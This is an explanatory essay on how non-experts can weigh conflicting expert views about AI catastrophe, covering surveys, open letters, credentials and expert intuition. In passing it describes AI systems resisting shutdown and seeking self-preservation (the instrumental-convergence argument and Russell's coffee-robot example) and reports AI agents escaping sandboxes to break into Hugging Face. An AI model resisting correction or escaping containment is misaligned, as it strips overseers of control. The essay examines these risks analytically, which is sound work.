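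Researchers with at least 1,000 citations took part 69% as often as the average person contacted, and industry researchers were also under-represented. The team paid $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to try to prevent people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, so campaigners did not dominate the sample. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, funded the survey, so a sceptic could reasonably want a similar survey with other funders.

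AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the response rate fell to 10% and the analysis covers 1,580 people. On the general question about extinction or a similar loss of power, the median answer rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the question, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance. Grace's team thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues sampled.

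A typical published researcher now gives roughly the figure Hinton defends, but Hinton was talking about extinction within ten years, while the survey question has no deadline and includes outcomes short of extinction. The survey is better evidence than a count of two laureates against one, because AI Impacts chose the people by a fixed rule before anyone knew their opinions, though it doesn't show that the 1,580 judgements were independent.

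The answers are also not very stable. In 2023 one version of the question asked about extinction caused by humans failing to control AI. This can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it. Yet 51% gave the narrower event at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the broader one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that they attract people who are optimistic about how far the field can go. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method, the survey's leader says people underestimate how robust the work is because of misunderstandings. That may be right about the sampling, but careful sampling doesn't make respondents' answers consistent.

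Samples chosen without a fixed rule can give almost any answer. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of five experts asked by The Conversation, three of whom said no. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of around 50% before a public talk at Harvard, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The event's organisers attributed the difference from the survey result partly to who chose to attend. Panels of people with good forecasting records have tended to give much lower figures than AI researchers.

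### Who signs, and who doesn't

Newspapers cite signatures more often than surveys. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are the first two names on it. Martin Hellman, who won the Turing Award for his work on cryptography, also signed, but LeCun did not. If Anyone Builds It says that more than 300 AI scientists signed.

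The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Andrew Yao, the 2000 Turing laureate, who co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article with them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

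A signature is a poor guide to how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can sign the 2023 sentence, since 1% is plenty to make preventing extinction a priority, while someone who thinks it is 20% might refuse to sign the 2025 statement because a ban looks unworkable.

A bigger problem is that nobody publishes the names of people who declined to sign or were never asked. If an organiser wrote to 400 scientists and 300 signed, that would suggest wide agreement. If the organiser wrote to 20,000 and 300 signed, it would suggest the opposite, but the published list would look the same. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from one year's papers at its six venues. If respondents to its 2023 survey were typical, roughly 12,600 of those people would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So 300 signatures are weak evidence of how many scientists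 agree, and a scientist's absence from the list is even weaker evidence of what that scientist thinks.

LeCun is an exception because he has said publicly why he disagrees. He also signed Mozilla's October 2023 letter, which argued that openness makes AI safer. A novice who saw only that letter, with LeCun's and Ng's names on it, might conclude that the leading scientists were more worried about companies closing off AI than about AI itself.

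Video interviews have the same selection bias as lists. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Palisade was more open about this bias than most organisers of open letters are. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, it acknowledges in its notes that it found people through its contacts, that those who agreed tended to have something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

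The tally of Turing laureates also depends on whom you include. Of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whom ACM honoured together, two are alarmed and one is not. Adding Yao and Hellman makes it four to one. About 80 people have won the award, and most have taken no prominent part in this argument. Others don't fit either side. Richard Sutton, a 2024 laureate who helped to found reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will probably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of fearing it. He might count on LeCun's side because he dismisses the alarm, but he expects an outcome close to the one that alarms Hinton.

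*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the two-to-one split as a warning in itself, arguing that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how their own machines work. It says that roughly all the Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe. That figure is a guess, but the contrast is fair. The disagreement is equally a reason to doubt LeCun's confidence that the danger is negligible and the book's confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone.

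### Why the climate comparison doesn't carry over

Credentials have helped settle a public scientific dispute before. In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), William Anderegg and three colleagues sorted 1,372 climate researchers into those convinced and those unconvinced by the evidence that humans are warming the planet, based on who had written official assessment reports or signed public statements. They then ranked the researchers by how many climate papers they had published and compared how often their best-known papers had been cited.

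Among the 50 researchers with the most climate papers, 2% were unconvinced by the evidence for human-caused climate change, as were 2.5% of the top 200. About 80% of the unconvinced group had published fewer than 20 climate papers, compared with fewer than 10% of the convinced group. Convinced researchers were therefore about 4.5 times as likely to have published at least 20. A novice could see from these counts that the two sides had very different publication records in climate science.

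Critics wrote to the journal, and Anderegg's team answered each of them. Jarle Aarstad objected that credibility is not the same as truth. The team replied that the public has to manage a risk, and that expert judgement is useful for this even when it isn't proof. Lawrence Bodenstein argued that paper and citation counts could reflect the size and influence of the majority, whose members cite each other, rather than the strength of its case. The team answered that the relative size of the two communities is itself useful context. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff criticised the study for putting people with quite different doubts under one label. The team defended its sorting as objective because it was based on what people had publicly signed.

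Bodenstein's point is serious, and paper counts alone can't answer it. The climate case survives it mainly because the underlying evidence is so strong, but a novice can't check that evidence himself. Sorting scientists by signatures is weaker still because, as with the AI statements, it left out those who signed nothing and worked on no official report.

Even if every criticism of the study failed, repeating it for AI catastrophe would not give a useful answer. Anderegg's team counted papers on the subject in dispute, and very few of the three laureates' citations are for papers on AI catastrophe. If someone ranked AI researchers by their papers on catastrophic risk, the worried side would probably win by as large a margin as the convinced climate scientists did, but mostly because sceptics seldom write such papers. A meteorologist who doubts that humans are warming the planet still publishes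 on climate as part of the job.

The two sides of the climate dispute had clearly different records, unlike the two sides in AI. Climate researchers could also test their main claim against independent measurements from thermometers, satellites, the oceans and ice cores, so someone who trusted the wrong colleague could find out from the data. Hinton and LeCun are arguing about machines that nobody has built, so neither they nor the researchers who agree with them have had that kind of correction.

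## Whether the credentials belong to the field in dispute

Counting climate scientists' papers was informative because the papers were about the climate. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), uses the climate dispute to work out how someone with a high-school education and web access could decide whom to believe. Part of her answer is a ranking of levels of expertise.

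### Anderson's ladder

| Rung | Who stands on it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Laypeople |
| 2 | People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science |
| 3 | Scientists with a PhD in another field |
| 4 | Scientists from another field with a useful skill, such as a statistician checking the statistics |
| 5 | Scientists with a PhD in the field |
| 6 | Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field |
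| 7 | Scientists whose work other experts in the field recognise and build on |
| 8 | Leaders of the field, who opened up major lines of research, created standard methods or won major prizes |

Anderson advises giving more weight to people on higher rungs, with the weight rising steeply over the top three. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all on rung 8 for machine learning, since backpropagation and convolutional networks are standard methods and their Turing Award is the kind of prize Anderson has in mind. Her ladder works well for comparing a climate scientist with a critic trained in another field, but it can't rank people on the same rung.

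Nearly every rung refers to "the field", so a novice has to decide which field a claim belongs to before using the ladder. That is easy for global warming but hard for AI catastrophe. A novice who doesn't think about it will probably pick the field in which the speaker is famous. In computer security, which matters for containing a dangerous system, the three laureates would probably be on rung 3 or 4.

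Anderson also marks scientists down for taking their ideas to the press or politicians before making their case to other experts. That counts against all three men, though less against Hinton and Bengio because of their *Science* article.

Anderson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement where experts have not reached a consensus. AI researchers have no consensus on extinction, so on her advice novices should not side with either camp yet. They can still favour precautions. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can apply criteria like Anderson's in any depth without expertise of their own.

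### Five questions in one

The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe combines at least five narrower ones, and they call for different training.

| Question | Training that bears on it | What the three men's records cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will present methods lead to superhuman systems? | Machine learning, cognitive science | A great deal, for all three |
| Would such systems pursue goals of their own? | Reinforcement learning, AI safety research, philosophy of action | Some of it, with Bengio's recent work the closest |
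| Could people contain them? | Computer security, control engineering, AI safety research | Little |
| How would states and firms behave? | Economics, political science, law, history | Hinton's and LeCun's years inside Google and Meta, and Bengio's work with governments |
| Which outcomes count as bad? | None in particular, though ethics can clarify the choices | Nothing that other citizens lack |

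LeCun most deserves a hearing on present methods. In a convolutional network, the same small filter passes over every part of an image, so the network can recognise a shape wherever it appears. LeCun learned from designing such networks how much a system's structure affects what it learns easily. His preference for world models over large language models draws on the same kind of knowledge, so a novice should take it seriously.

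Richard Sutton, the reinforcement-learning laureate, also doubts language models, but for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said they get no feedback in ordinary use on whether they did the right thing, so they can't learn from experience as an animal does.

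Patel replied that models trained towards correct answers had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed able to pursue a goal. Sutton said that mathematics was mostly computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become stuck in it and lost to those who didn't, though he admitted he was speculating about why. Sutton's agreement with LeCun carries some weight because they come from different traditions.

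Bengio's record, however, is closer than LeCun's to the systems they are arguing about. He and his colleagues introduced attention, a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of its input, to machine translation, and today's language models depend on it. LeCun also accepts that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge one day. If he is right about language models, it will take longer to emerge, but he has not shown that it will be safe.

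A rough calculation shows how much a novice could gain by deferring to LeCun on the question he knows best. Suppose the novice thinks there is a 50% chance of superhuman systems within ten years. If they arrive, he puts the chance that firms or states deploy them carelessly at 80%, the chance that such systems then pursue harmful goals at 50%, and the chance that people fail to contain them at 50%:

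> 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

This gives Hinton's 10%. If LeCun persuades the novice that superhuman systems have only a 5% chance of arriving in that time, the result falls to 1%. To reach 0.1%, the novice would also have to cut the combined chance of the other three steps from 20% to 2%, and LeCun's prizes give him no special authority on those steps. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to make weapons.

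The same calculation is a problem for Hinton, because he needs all four factors to be fairly high and his record mainly qualifies him to judge the first. Trusting him on neural networks is not a reason to trust him on how governments will behave.

### Goals and values

Sutton is arguably better placed than any of the three to judge whether a superhuman system would have goals, since reinforcement learning is the study of systems that pursue rewards. He told Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that language models don't have one. If he is right, today's chatbots are less like independent agents than they appear, but any truly intelligent successor will have goals by definition, leaving open whether those goals would suit us.

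As a new Turing Award laureate in 2025, Richard Sutton called those who predict doom "out of line", according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to develop and the outcome to be an "unalloyed good". He also called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe". He was still presenting his vision for superintelligence in a May 2026 lecture at MIT, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

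Sutton's view that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity is partly a value judgement. If AI systems peacefully took over all important decisions over two centuries, while people had fewer children and eventually died out, Sutton and Hinton could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. More knowledge of neural networks would not settle that disagreement.

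Anderson says that scientists have no special expertise on value judgements and that ordinary people in a democracy are entitled to challenge them. Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, makes a similar point from his experience as a science journalist during the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors knew far more than other people about slowing a virus, but they had no exclusive knowledge of how to weigh personal freedom against illness and death. A Turing Award likewise gives no extra weight to Sutton's preference for succession, or to anyone's preference for human survival.

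Sutton's optimism, though, depends on a prediction about how people and machines will behave as well as on his values. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he thinks AI and human flourishing can both come from "decentralized cooperation". Someone could share all his values and still think that prediction naive.

Survey wording can hide the difference between a forecast and a value judgement. In the AI Impacts survey, someone with Sutton's outlook might assign a high probability to a permanent loss of human power but a very low one to an "extremely bad" outcome. This matters less for the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun, since neither has argued that AI should replace us.

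### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts "epistemic trespassers" when they pass judgement in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and a second Nobel for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat diseases. When researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud. Vitamin C manufacturers funded his campaign for the vitamin.

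Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Some questions, which he calls hybridized, need evidence or skills from several fields. Researchers studying what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is clearly a hybridized question too. Ballantyne argues that specialists who realise that a question is hybridized, and that they lack the other fields' evidence or skills, have reason to lower their confidence unless they have a good defence.

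Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks they seldom work:

- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* Ballantyne is happy to say this of astrology. LeCun comes close to saying it of AI safety when he complains that many people in it have an agenda to push. But a dismissal like this won't convince outsiders who don't already share it, as a LessWrong post, *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, points out.
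- *My own field's evidence settles the question.* LeCun could use this if he could show that no method will ever produce a superhuman system, because there would then be nothing to contain. He can't, since he expects one eventually. Hinton can't use it at all, because his warning also depends on politics and containment.
- *My skills carry over.* This is probably the defence that most people have in mind when they cite a laureate on AI risk.

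In a 1941 experiment on whether skills carry over to new tasks, boys shot at an underwater target with a BB gun, and some of them first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys adjusted faster than the others, because the same principle still applied. People also carry skills over when they shouldn't. Researchers asked middle-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three-quarters gave a number.

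Hinton won his prizes for getting neural networks to learn. Superhuman systems would probably be neural networks too, so one could argue that his skills carry over to them. But a network can learn a task extremely well and still resist being switched off. Ballantyne would want to see a record of good judgement on the new question, which none of the three can yet have.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that to be justified, an outsider must also know how and to whom to defer. In this case, that would mean taking security engineers and political scientists seriously as well as other machine-learning researchers.

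Ballantyne suggests that specialists can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists began to claim that free will was an illusion. They can also limit their confident claims to the part of the question that belongs to their own field, or work with people from the other fields, which Ballantyne compares to obtaining a right of way across someone's land. Bengio has done the most to work with people from other fields, through LawZero and the International AI Safety Report, and that is a reason to trust the report on matters outside machine learning.

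LeCun's expertise covers his forecast that no superior intelligence will appear in the next three years, but not his lack of worry about extinction. The second claim is also more confident, because putting the risk near zero means ruling out nearly every way it could happen. Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the risk, which is closer to the modesty Ballantyne recommends. People can fairly start from a low estimate without any expertise, since most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong. But someone who had never trained a neural network could make the same argument, so LeCun's credentials add nothing to it.

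### Does the subject have any experts?

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, asks in the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is hard to answer for AI catastrophe, which has no agreed degree, professional body or list of members. If people who worry about extinction set up institutes and call themselves the experts, they could accuse LeCun of trespassing on a field that they were merely the first to claim.

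Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, so someone can trespass on a field that has no agreed list of members. But other people must have the evidence and skills that the outsider lacks. Computer security has such people, so a machine-learning researcher who makes confident claims about sandboxes can trespass there. Perhaps no one knows enough to answer the whole question of AI catastrophe reliably, in which case LeCun, Hinton and their critics are all in the same position. An accusation of trespassing therefore makes sense only if the accuser specifies which part of the question is at issue and who knows more about it.

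The LessWrong post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, from around 2023, concludes that forecasting the outcome of AI progress has no "real experts". The poster gives the three pioneers as much credit as any other deep learning expert for their long experience, but ranks them behind the researchers who build the newest models because the three had produced only one major paper in the previous five years. This is a fair objection to relying on them for details of current systems. It matters less for questions about what people should do with a machine that doesn't exist, where the engineers who train today's models have no obvious advantage either.

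The poster also gives Hinton, Bengio and LeCun extra credit for backing neural networks when most researchers preferred symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic. A single successful bet is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because some unpopular ideas succeed and people remember those who backed them. If 1,000 researchers each picked one of 50 unpopular approaches at random, and one approach succeeded, about 20 of them would have picked it. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did much of the work that made neural networks succeed.

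The poster argues that even that credit may be too generous, because the pioneers chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain. The poster thinks the networks probably succeed because they can represent information in very many dimensions, and notes that backpropagation is little like how brains learn. A commenter objected that the brain may owe its abilities to the same kind of representation, in which case imitating it was a sensible strategy. The commenter has a point, since a working example like the brain is a good reason to think that something is possible.

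In 2022 Hinton proposed a learning method closer to the biology of the brain, and while working on it he came to think that backpropagation would beat any brain-inspired method. According to the poster in the exchange, this made him worry about superintelligence. He had spent decades looking for more brain-like methods, so it is to his credit that he gave up a long-held view. This shows that he responds to evidence about learning methods, but how a superior learner would treat us is a separate question.

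Finally, the poster says that the pioneers failed to predict how fast AI would advance from about 2018 to 2023, as did "pretty much everyone else". The claim is too sweeping, since some researchers bet heavily on larger models, but it fits the three men and most of their colleagues. The poster concludes that a novice should give the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but give any single expert less weight than on most other problems. Physicists predicting the power of an atomic bomb, or climatologists predicting warming, had much more evidence to work from.

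A subject can have no real experts even if some of the people who speak about it rank above others. Thomas Grundmann argues in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that an expert must know more than most people and must also be competent by an absolute standard. On Grundmann's account, Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, though we now know that the earth goes round the sun. The phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert on personality, however many skulls he studied, because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull.

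People who have spent years on AI catastrophe could resemble either man. If they have the best available evidence and sound methods, they are experts even if they turn out to be wrong. If nobody can forecast what superhuman systems will do, reading every paper on the subject will not make anyone an expert forecaster. A novice can't tell which is true from these people's posts or publications. A lack of experts wouldn't favour LeCun either, because nobody could then forecast that the outcome will be safe.

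### When to trust an expert's gut

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but mostly didn't. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly professionals can misjudge things, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose snap judgements were impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that people can develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer signs of what will happen next, and they have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

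Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before a blood test showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Traders who pick individual stocks don't meet them, because the price already reflects any useful public information. People can also be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail.

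Designing neural networks meets both conditions quite well. A researcher changes the design, trains the network and measures the error, often within hours or days, and similar changes tend to have similar effects. Decades of this should have given Hinton, Bengio and LeCun good instincts about what a network will learn. Whether present methods will produce superhuman systems is harder to judge, because researchers get feedback on each new model but have had none on that longer-term prediction.

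Nobody has had any practice with AI catastrophes. Intuition is no more promising for predicting how states will behave over decades, even among people with the right training. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. So when Hinton tells the Guardian that his gut feeling is that we are still in control, or LeCun says he isn't worried at all, a novice should give the feeling very little weight. How sure they sound doesn't help either, because Kahneman and Klein found confidence an unreliable guide to accuracy. These limits apply to intuition, however, so if Hinton or LeCun gives an argument whose steps other people can check, it doesn't need a trained instinct behind it.

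Containment is the hardest case to classify, because engineers do get prompt feedback about present systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the engineers learned that the sandboxes had failed. But feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease himself. If engineers contain one system after another that is less capable than they are, they will grow more confident, but what they learned could be wrong for the first system that is more capable.

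LeCun would presumably answer that AI will improve gradually, as he argued in Seoul. Each system would be only a little more capable than the last, and engineers could correct their mistakes as they went. If progress comes in large jumps, experience with today's systems will prepare engineers poorly for tomorrow's. The value of that experience therefore depends on the speed of progress, one of the things Hinton and LeCun disagree about.

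## Knowledge of AI safety research as a credential

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field has no agreed list of members, but a novice can still ask whether a researcher knows its main ideas. That knowledge seems more relevant to Hinton and LeCun's disagreement about AI risk than a prize for backpropagation.

Many AI researchers don't know AI safety research well. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, a novice could discount sceptics who haven't read it.

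### Whom Field asked, and what

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. About 100 were PhD students and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. About 10% responded. To qualify, participants needed at least a year's postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job or one accepted peer-reviewed paper. Field also invited people from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, an AI safety programme, and they make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Field ran the project as a fellow there, and the fellowship funded it.

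Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four terms came from machine learning and four from safety research, and each set included both general and specialised terms.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
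| Logistic regression | A basic way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on each other | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
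| Scalable oversight | Supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

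Instrumental convergence is central to the usual argument for catastrophe, which Swoboda and colleagues set out in steps. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. An AI system with a badly specified goal would have reasons to keep running, gain resources and stop people from changing the goal, because these help with almost any goal. If people noticed the mistake and tried to switch the system off, it might resist. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were.

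People can be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Most machine-learning training is a form of empirical risk minimization, so some of the 43% had probably done it without knowing the name. Similarly, 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", which describes the reasoning behind that prediction.

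Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had used the language model Claude to extract common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts, and turned the top nine into these statements. AGI here means AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
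| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
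| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two outlooks in the answers. Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that we could turn it off and that the risks were overstated, while those who expected it to have self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should be concerned. Most respondents, including many who hardly knew AI safety terms, wanted researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously.

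### What went with familiarity

Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, which is the square of the correlation.

The differences look larger as percentages. Of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

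Field concludes that expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily bring expertise in its safety, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Yampolskiy is hardly neutral, as he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Field cites that estimate as one extreme of expert opinion and LeCun's estimate of below 1% as the other.

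The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Field argues this is because they worry about future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of existing ones. But a sceptic could reverse Field's argument and say that people worry because they don't know enough machine learning. Most researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues took roughly that view of other people's concerns, though they may have been thinking of the general public. A novice who chose experts by their knowledge of safety research would lean towards the worried side, while one who chose them by their knowledge of machine learning would lean slightly towards the less worried side.

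### Did the reading change anyone's mind?

People who are already worried about AI may choose to read about it. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers are worried, and that half of the worried and a tenth of the rest read the safety literature. Then 10 of the 18 readers (56%) are worried, compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers (12%), even though reading has changed nobody's mind.

Now suppose that reading does persuade people. Only 12 of the 100 are worried at first, and 18 read the literature for reasons unrelated to worry. Two of those 18 were already worried, and the literature convinces 8 of the other 16.

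| | Worried people read more | Reading persuades people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried at the start | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Readers worried at the end | 10 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Non-readers worried at the end | 10 of 82 | 10 of 82 |

Field asked people about their familiarity with AI safety research only once, so the survey can't show whether reading it made them concerned about AI risk or their concern led them to read it. Even if the reading did persuade them, the arguments might still be wrong. Most people who know the technical vocabulary of astrology, for example, believe in it. Readers of AI safety research also encounter mostly one side of the debate. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly papers that argue systematically against extinction risk.

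The small group of safety researchers probably explains a good part of Field's result. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which fits a group of seven people. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AIs off, because their average was 1.29. They were probably also among the 20 to 26 respondents familiar with scalable oversight, of whom only 15%, or three or four people, agreed. Without the safety researchers, three or four out of 13 to 19 would have agreed, or a little over a fifth, and the gap with the less familiar respondents' 41% would shrink from 26 points to about 19.

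The same seven respondents could have produced much of the −0.23 correlation. They gave "overstated" an average of 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they averaged 3 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 and the others averaged a little over 1, which is a guess, these differences alone would give a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity had no connection with opinion among the other respondents. People usually apply for an AI safety fellowship because they already take the subject seriously, so selection is especially likely in this group.

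Beliefs about how fast AI will advance could also explain why the people who worry more about AI risk have read more safety research. The safety researchers were much more inclined than academics to think existing methods can produce AGI. Someone who shares LeCun's doubts about those methods has less reason to worry and less reason to read about scalable oversight. Reading about oversight wouldn't show whether those doubts are correct.

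Field ran a small experiment on whether reading changes opinions. After rating the statements, each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. The passages were Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future, and a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI. The WIRED article served as the baseline because it didn't mention extinction. Respondents' concern rose slightly after reading, but too little to show that the passages had an effect.

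If people were sceptical mainly because they had never met the arguments, a short introduction should reduce their scepticism at least a little. The experiment is weak evidence against Field's explanation, though, because each passage took under five minutes to read and only 87 people got past that stage, about 22 per passage. Field attributes the lack of change in people's views to robust worldviews, which fits poorly with the idea that sceptics haven't come across the research.

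### Other evidence on learning and selection

The AI Impacts survey can't separate learning from selection either, since worry may have led some respondents to think more about smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot about them gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. An appendix table by Grace and colleagues shows a much bigger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of the first group were above 10%, so the extinction medians are safer to use.

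*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to separating learning from selection because it surveyed the same people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The study matched 89 people's estimates of the risk across the two surveys.

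| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people who knew little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as those who knew a lot, so the newcomers' worry didn't come from long study of the literature. But everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so knowledge and worry could still be linked in the wider population.

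The newcomers' rise suggests that hearing the arguments can also increase worry. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the study had no control group. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. An hour with LeCun might have made the same people less worried. The drop among the experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

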